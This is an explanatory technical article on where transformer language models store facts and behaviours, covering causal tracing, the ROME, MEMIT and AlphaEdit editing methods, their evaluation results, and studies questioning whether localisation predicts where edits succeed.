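# Where neural networks store behaviours in their weights, and why targeted edits can fail to change them

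## What it means for weights to store a behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, and everything a language model does afterwards (completing a fact, closing a bracket, ending an answer) depends on them. The weights aren't labelled by behaviour, so researchers who want to correct one behaviour without retraining the whole network first try to find the parts it depends on, a task called localisation. They then change those parts and check what else changed.

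In the standard example, a GPT language model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for making such a model answer "Paris" while leaving its other answers unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the method alters a single matrix of about 10 million weights. Whether that matrix stored the fact in the first place is harder to establish, and depends on what "stored" means.

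### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations, the intermediate values it computes, are recalculated for each input. Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers (GPT-2 XL has 48). Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

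Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. For each token, a head computes a set of proportions over the tokens up to that point and adds to the stream a mixture of information from those tokens in those proportions. This moves information between positions. In the Space Needle prompt, for example, the final "of" has no connection with Seattle until attention brings information from "Needle". The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a last matrix, W, to get back to the stream's length.

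Much of the work on editing facts concerns that last matrix, and its arithmetic is short. Call the hidden activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and the columns of the matrix w₁, w₂ and so on. Leaving out a constant term, the block adds to the stream

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

Each column is a fixed vector, and its activation sets how much of it is added to the stream. If someone adds a vector d to column 7, the output changes by h₇d. The change is 2d when h₇ is 2, and there is no change when h₇ is zero, however large d is. Activations of exactly zero are common with ReLU, the function used in the original transformer, because it replaces every negative number with zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, so its activations are often close to zero rather than exactly zero, and the edit still changes the output slightly.

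A change to one column therefore affects the layer's output only on inputs where h₇ is non-zero, which makes targeted editing look possible. But it affects all of those inputs, including any unrelated to the Space Needle.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) build on this formula in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they treat each hidden unit as one memory. The unit's row of incoming weights is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its column wⱼ is the value that the block adds when the pattern appears. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole list h as the key and the whole matrix as the store, so a fact need not be stored in any one column.

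### Local and distributed storage

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted two ways a network can store items. A local representation gives each item its own unit. A distributed representation, which the paper argued for, spreads each item over many units and uses each unit for many items. Each connection then helps store many patterns, so a particular memory has no single location.

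A network with distributed representations learns a new item through very slight changes to a very large number of weights. These changes all help the new item, so their effects add up. Their effects on an unrelated item mostly cancel, because some help and some hurt, but their effects on a similar item do not. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its output for gorillas shifts the same way, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns of activity. Hinton and colleagues considered this generalisation a virtue, but granted that the same effect is interference when the network has to learn a list of unrelated facts. It also makes it hard to change the network's output for chimpanzees without changing its output for gorillas.

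Damage should also affect the two schemes differently. If each word had its own unit, destroying one unit would erase only that word. With distributed storage, performance should decline a little over many items. This is called graceful degradation, and the textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) lists it among the attractions of such networks. Hinton and colleagues tested this on a network that mapped 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, but in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

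Adding noise to every connection of the intermediate units cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining restored it much faster than the network had first learned. Accuracy improved even on words left out of the retraining, because every weight helped store every word. The network had only 80 units and learned 20 words, so these results may not apply to a model as large as GPT-2 XL.

Some writers hold that language models store facts in a fully distributed way. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay in ICLR Blogposts, denies that there is any specific spot for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but offers no experiment of its own. Measurements suggest something between a single location and full distribution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four models of seven to eight billion weights, two of which generate text by filling in masked tokens rather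 than from left to right. In all four, the MLP blocks of the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, mattered most for recalling a fact. This result doesn't pinpoint where an individual fact is stored. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) summarises the research as linking facts to MLP layers but finding them spread over many layers, and judges that the methods for locating them often lack precision.

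Hinton and colleagues described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Different sorts of thing have separate modules, and the items within each module are mixed together. This is also a reasonable first picture of a transformer. One reason for the mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input or of the computation) than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

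### Structural signals

Besides facts, the weights hold structural signals, which are internal signals that organise processing and carry no particular fact. The plainest example is position. GPT models add a vector for each token's place in the text before the first layer runs. Syntax is another example. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found individual neurons in recurrent networks (an older design that takes in text one step at a time) that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

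A third example is the signal for when to stop. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves and never reach an answer. According to *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), Takehi and colleagues had a much stronger model edit one such model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and stopped the loops by changing 131,072 weights, roughly one in 6,000. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that the stronger model had traced the failure to a single direction, which it removed from the MLP weights of two layers. Models use signals like this in almost any text, so a careless change to one can do far more widespread damage than a careless change to what a model stores about the Space Needle.

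### Three meanings of "stored"

A claim that a model stores "Seattle" at some layer may mean only that the answer is readable there. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. For the residual stream, they can use a simpler method, which is to multiply the vector at a middle layer by the model's final matrix, as if the network ended there, and see which tokens score highest. A successful readout shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with the property.

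The claim may instead mean that the behaviour causally depends on that part of the network, so interfering with the part changes the answer. In the best-known test, causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject's name in the prompt and then restore internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, show that these two meanings can point to layers that are far apart. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown". "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 3, while causal tracing placed the fact at layer 18. For "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the layers were 2 and 14. Benz and colleagues suspect that the early "Seattle" was a match with the word "downtown" and had little to do with the Space Needle. A third wording, with "downtown" near the start of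 the sentence instead of at the end, supports this explanation. Tracing again pointed to layer 14, but "Seattle" did not show up early.

The causal tests also gave inconsistent locations, tracing three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to three different layers (12, 16 and 20). These are single prompts, which Benz and colleagues present as exploratory rather than statistical evidence. Negative results from causal tests are also ambiguous. If removing some information leaves the behaviour intact, the network may never have used that information, or it may have a second copy or another route to the same answer.

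To someone who wants to repair a model, "stored" tends to have a more practical meaning, which is that changing these weights will change the answer. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights produced the original answer. The residual stream is a sum, so a block that contributed nothing to "Seattle" can still add a vector large enough to make "Paris" win. Benz and colleagues saw signs of this when they edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 to give Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany. Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa among the ten top-scoring tokens came at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" ranked first as early as layer 24. Editing at layer 7, which they had chosen by causal tracing, gave much the same result. The model produced the new answer differently from the old one, and Benz and colleagues doubt that the edit updated the original knowledge.

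### Targeted edits and their tests

A targeted edit is a change to a small, chosen part of the weights that is meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Researchers test whether the edit succeeds on its target, so that the Space Needle prompt now yields "Paris". They also test whether it generalises to rephrasings, because an edit that works for only one wording has hardly changed the fact. Finally, they check for collateral damage, meaning unwanted change in other behaviours. The model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

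The names for these tests vary. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the names reliability, generalisation and locality, where locality means that unrelated prompts keep their answers. Benz and colleagues instead use "locality" to mean that the edit is confined to few weights.

Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. Meng and colleagues used several methods to insert false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning trained one layer further on the new fact, and a constrained version also limited how much any weight could change. Their own method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to one MLP matrix.

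| GPT-J | Success on target | Success on rephrasings | Neighbouring subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning succeeded on every target but got nearly nine in ten neighbouring subjects wrong. Constrained fine-tuning left the neighbours intact but failed on half of the rephrasings. ROME did well on targets, rephrasings and neighbours, though its score on neighbours fell by about four points. The scoring is lenient, because an edit counts as a success if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if some other word is more probable than both.

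The choice of which other facts to check after an edit matters as much as the scoring. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and checked it on facts drawn at random, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On their separate set of false facts, where they checked neighbouring subjects, fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. The random facts showed almost none of the damage because it falls mostly on subjects that resemble the target. Success on the target can also be fragile. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites later work in which it dropped when testers asked natural questions, let the model answer freely or made one edit after another.

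An edit can also be too small to noticeably change a behaviour. A plateau is the range of weight changes over which a measured behaviour stays nearly constant. Its width depends on the behaviour and on the kind of change, so an edit that breaks one behaviour may leave another nearly unchanged.

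## How a fact is traced to a layer and rewritten there

Meng and colleagues wanted GPT-2 XL to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, so they had to choose which of the model's 48 MLP blocks to edit. They narrowed the choice with causal tracing. They then calculated a change to the chosen block's last matrix, W, that produces the new answer and disturbs the matrix's other outputs as little as possible. Many later methods follow the same two steps, and researchers call them locate-then-edit methods.

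### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal state, meaning the residual-stream vector of each token after each layer. In the second run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore the saved state at one token and one layer, then let the rest of the calculation continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried some of the missing information to the output.

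The amount of recovery is the state's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

The total effect is the drop that the noise caused in the first place, so it sets how much there is to recover.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27%. Restoring only the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. The effect at the earlier site was a new finding. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of "Needle" can't depend on the later words that ask for a location. The state must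 therefore contribute information about the Space Needle in general.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention heads separately. At the last token of the subject, MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They restored about ten neighbouring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring one block's output generally did almost nothing, so the evidence points to a band of MLP blocks rather than a single block.

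A further test restored a state while keeping the MLP outputs at the subject's last token noisy. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped recover the answer, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. Keeping the attention outputs noisy instead produced no such contrast. So the early states seem to affect the answer mainly through the MLP blocks above them.

Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in an encoding of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store a given fact equally well. Later work found that the layer to which a fact is traced does not predict which layer is best to edit.

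### The MLP matrix as a memory

The editing step treats the matrix W as a store of key-value pairs, where the key k is the full vector of hidden activations and the value is the output Wk. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, a matrix could return the exact value for each. Keys that overlap interfere with one another, and the best available matrix is then the one that minimizes the total squared error, Σ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖². Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at this minimum.

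Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. At the minimum the derivative of the error is zero, which gives

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that cancels later. It measures how often and how strongly pairs of hidden activations occur together.

ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that keeps the same total error as small as possible while returning exactly v∗ for one chosen key k∗. The standard method for a minimum with a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term to the equation:

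W′C = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ

Here L is a column vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, so nobody needs to know the values that the matrix already stores. What remains is (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The condition W′k∗ = v∗ then fixes L:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator of this fraction is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the matrix currently returns. The edit has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

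ROME still needs a key, k∗, for the Space Needle and a value, v∗, for being in Paris. To get k∗, Meng and colleagues fed the model the subject's name after each of 50 short, random, model-generated texts and averaged the hidden activations at the name's last token. To get v∗, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the block's output at that token by gradient descent until the model predicted "Paris". A penalty kept the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they had been, so that the model wouldn't start treating the landmark as a different kind of thing. They estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

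Because the search picks v∗ for its power to produce "Paris", success on the original prompt is close to guaranteed.

### Why an edit leaks

A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let C and W both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself, and let the edit make k∗ = (1, 0) return v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so L = (−1, 1). Multiplying L by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

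The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1), at right angles to it, still returns itself. But an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Its overlap with k∗ is 0.6, and it has received 0.6 of the change. In general, for any key k,

change in output = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

When C is the identity, the last factor is the dot product of the two keys divided by the dot product of k∗ with itself. Similar landmarks probably produce similar keys, so much of an edit to the Space Needle would also apply to them.

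C affects which other keys' outputs the edit changes. Suppose the key k = (0.6, 0.8) turns up so often in the Wikipedia sample that C is the identity plus 10kkᵀ. The same formula now applies only 8% of the change to that key's output, which becomes roughly (0.52, 0.88). The key (0, 1), whose output the first version of the edit left unchanged, now returns about (0.65, 0.35). ROME therefore limits changes to the outputs of keys that are common in its sample, partly by allowing larger changes for rare ones.

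Leakage from single edits looked modest. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 96.4% on rephrasings, and the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, but it still gave another physicist, Robert Millikan, the same field as before. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and models changed by constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark, which needs a second edit.

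### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues, also in 2022, looked for facts at a finer scale, in individual hidden units that they called knowledge neurons. As Meng and colleagues describe the method, it uses gradients to score how strongly an answer depends on each unit and selects the units with the highest scores. It then edits the fact by adding a scaled copy of the new answer's token vector to those units' MLP weights. Dai and colleagues developed the method on BERT, a model that fills in masked words. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit, and its score on neighbouring subjects dropped by about five points. This result gives little support for rewriting facts in GPT models through single neurons, although GPT-2 XL is a different kind of network from the one the method was developed on. Editing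 a unit can also fail to produce a new answer even when the old answer depends on that unit.

### Many edits at once

ROME works poorly for changing thousands of facts one after another, because each edit also changes what the layer outputs for the keys of earlier edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) made 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J. The model then gave the desired answer for 21.0% of the facts, down from 26.4% before any editing.

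Their replacement, MEMIT, solves for all the new facts together. If K₁ holds the new keys as columns and R holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, the change to one layer's matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones (15,000 is typical). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the new facts together with the error on the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited key would return (0.5, 0.5) under MEMIT and the unrelated key would return (0.3, 1.1), so both the edit and the leakage would be half as large as under ROME.

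MEMIT makes up the shortfall partly by spreading each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to the MLP blocks of layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT finds the residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer and measures how far the current vector is from it. It then makes an edit at layer 3 meant to cover one sixth of that distance. Because this edit changes the keys that reach layer 4, MEMIT reruns the model before making the next edit, which is meant to cover one fifth of the remaining distance. It continues in this way up to layer 8, where the edit is meant to cover all that remains. Each matrix therefore changes less than it would if it held the whole edit.

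After 10,000 MEMIT edits in a single batch, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% when the prompt was rephrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as before. But those facts were drawn at random from a large set, so the score would not reflect most damage to neighbouring subjects.

Batching matters a good deal. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. Scores on neighbouring subjects declined steadily, as they did with ROME, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

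### Keeping edits away from old keys

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to remove the leakage instead of balancing it against the edit. It collects keys for knowledge that should be preserved and finds the directions orthogonal to all of them, known as their null space. A projection matrix P then restricts the edit to those directions. For any preserved key k, Pk = 0, so adding ΔP to the weights changes that key's output by ΔPk = 0, however large the original edit Δ is.

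Suppose (0.6, 0.8) in the small example is a key to preserve. The only direction it leaves unused is (0.8, −0.6). Restricting the edit to that direction gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edited key still returns (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) now returns itself exactly. The unprotected key (0, 1) returns (0.75, 0.25), which is worse than its result under either version of ROME. Protecting (0, 1) as well would use up the second dimension and leave no direction for any edit.

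A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, but a large sample of text uses nearly all of them at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as unused when the sampled keys barely extend along it, and someone has to choose the cut-off. It also adds a penalty for disturbing the keys of earlier edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee covers only the keys in the original sample and depends on locating the subject's key correctly.

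### How the editors score now

The near-perfect scores of 2022 came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from ordinary question-answering datasets, then scored the models' freely written answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. Two of the six, which store new facts in added modules without changing the original weights, lowered the average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

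Most earlier tests had used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it would have predicted each one. A mistake on the first token then can't spoil the second. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one by one, on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B:

| How the answer is produced and scored | ROME | MEMIT |
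|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, scored by matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model writes freely, cut at the right length | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Same, with another model judging the answer | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Same, but the model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Same, with task instructions in the prompt | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest loss by far comes from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This may be partly because ROME's search for v∗ rewards the tokens of the new answer regardless of what follows them. But some of the rambling may be the model's normal behaviour, since task instructions reduced it. None of these tests requires the model to use the new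 fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, where edits often fail.

Long sequences of edits do far more harm. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. A form of fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of its edits, but the models then answered at most about a fifth of unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT did best when Yang and colleagues gave it all 1,000 facts in one batch, but no method they tried in batches reached a 30% success rate.

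Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, got better results from MEMIT with a single batch of 10,000 facts. When writing freely, the edited Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 75.7% of the questions and 50.9% of the rephrased ones. The questions and scoring differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both studies found clear damage. In the 2025 tests by Wan, Lao and colleagues, only 10.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, though this strict measure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. On Phi-2, a smaller model, the same number of MEMIT edits cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 57.0% to 45.2%. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell from 89.6% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

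Wan and colleagues' own method leaves the original weights unchanged, including the shared matrix. A second network generates the weights of one extra neuron for each question that seems to concern an edited fact. On Llama-3-8B, the method produced 98.9% of the new answers and left 85.0% of unrelated answers unchanged, but it produced the new answer for only 61.3% of rephrased questions. These results fit the idea that much of the damage comes from writing many facts into weights that other behaviours use.

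AlphaEdit lasts longer than ROME or MEMIT under repeated editing, up to a point. Suresh and Hariharan made edits in batches of 100 and measured how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one:

| Model | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
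| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

The test compares two candidate answers, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. Scores on rephrasings and neighbouring subjects also converged on roughly 50% at 5,000 edits, which suggests that the models had lost the old facts along with the new ones. The edits may have used up the free directions, but GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Even at 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on neighbouring subjects had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, so protecting a sample of keys evidently doesn't protect everything close to the edited facts.

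Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and after about 5,000 it became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text. Replacing a suspect piece of the original code seemed to fix the incoherence in the unedited models but not in the edited ones, so they could not tell whether a bug or the edits caused it.

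Whether the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B but largely failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for this. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because the unedited model already scored close to 50% on these comparisons.

A model can score well on tests of its edits even when the edits have ruined it. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, yet every edit counted as a success and the scores on neighbouring facts looked ordinary. The three included AlphaEdit on a Qwen model and MEMIT on a Mistral model, although for the Mistral model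 the experimenters had estimated the key statistics from less text than the published settings call for.

*Moir* (2026) found that the choice of text can determine whether AlphaEdit damages a model's other abilities. With keys sampled from Wikipedia, editing Qwen3 brought its scores on grade-school mathematics and programming close to zero. With the key statistics that *Moir* proposes instead, both scores stayed near their original level. Wikipedia contains little code or worked arithmetic, so AlphaEdit may have treated directions that Qwen3 needs for those tasks as free to overwrite. The scores of OLMo2 and Llama 3 did not collapse with either sample.

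## Whether tracing shows where an edit will work

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the best place to change a behaviour is where tracing found it. "Stored" can mean that an answer depends on some part of the network, or that changing this part is the way to change the answer, and the assumption treats these two meanings as the same. Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT on this basis. The approach is still used for unlearning, which means training a model to lose knowledge or an ability. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), for example, ranks a model's modules by their causal effect on hazardous knowledge, edits the highest-ranked ones, and compares the results with those of methods that update the whole network.

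If tracing shows where an edit will work, edits should work better at the locations it identifies than elsewhere. In most direct tests they did not, with some exceptions.

### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the model's 28 layers, and used ROME to replace it with a false fact at nine different layers, one at a time. This gave them two numbers for each fact at each of those layers:

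tracing effect = indirect effect / total effect

rewrite score = (P(new answer, after edit) − P(new answer, before edit)) / (1 − P(new answer, before edit))

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring the states recovers. Both numbers equal 1 when the intervention has its full effect. On a prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 when noise hides the subject. If restoring some MLP outputs brought the probability back to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

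Meng and colleagues had identified layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J (3 to 8 counting from zero) by averaging tracing effects over many facts. For many individual facts, however, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME could still rewrite those facts at layer 6. Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 had slightly lower rewrite scores there (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero.

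Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But tracing was equally uninformative about how edits affected rephrasings and neighbouring subjects. The same was true on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting internal states to zero instead of adding noise.

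Replacing a fact might also be the wrong test, since a new fact need not be stored where the old one was. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems. In the first two, they erased a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer and strengthened a fact by raising it. In the third, they trained the model to give whatever answer it had given when noise hid the subject. In the fourth, called fact forcing, they tried to make the model give the true answer despite the noise, which is the closest of the four to causal tracing. They attempted each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers.

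Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. The largest gain came in fact forcing with fine-tuning of five layers, where the explained share rose from 63.4% to 66.6%. In the other problems the gain was about 1.5 points at most, even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to be useful. Fact forcing has little practical use, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better for it than following the tracing results.

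Hase and colleagues suggest as an explanation that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about the subject builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. But, as they admit, swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

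They don't conclude that causal tracing is useless. It helped show the role of the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

### Random-edit controls

Many studies locate a behaviour, edit the network there, and treat the edit's success as confirmation of the location. But a successful edit shows only that changing that place is enough to control the behaviour. The original behaviour may still have come from elsewhere, since an edited layer can outweigh the others even if it added nothing to the original answer.

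A random-edit control tests whether the chosen location mattered by making a matched edit at a random location or in a random direction. If the random edits fail where the targeted one succeeds, the location mattered, at least for that way of editing. If they succeed as often as the targeted edit, its success is no evidence about location. For example, ROME scores high at layer 6, but it also scores high at nearly every other layer, so the layer 6 score is not strong evidence for that layer in particular.

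Edits at random places should match the edit at the traced place in size, number of trainable weights and amount of training. The comparison should also account for damage to the model's other abilities, because an edit that wrecks the model will remove almost any behaviour.

Even a control that seems to support a location can mislead. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method called inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method steers the model by adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output as the model generates text. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average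 on true ones.

Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, scoring the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. The probe-selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. A head where the probe does badly may therefore get a poor vector.

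To remove this bias, they searched for the best edit at each location by training. Their training objective, IPO, comes from work on aligning models with human preferences. For a question with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, training minimizes

[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

π is the edited model's probability for an answer, and π₀ is the original model's. The two logarithms together measure how much the edit has raised the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. Training pushes this margin towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), and not beyond it, which limits how much the model changes in other ways.

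The remaining step was to confine the edit to chosen heads. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector, o, and adds Wo to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch made a rank-one edit to W, written so that the new output is

Wo + (a·o)Wb

The vector b has a separate block of numbers for each head. The method sets every block to zero except those of the chosen heads, so the edit can write to the stream only through these heads. The number a·o sets the edit's strength for each input. As described, the method restricts only b in this way, so the strength can depend on the outputs of all the heads in the layer, which makes the edits a little less local than they sound.

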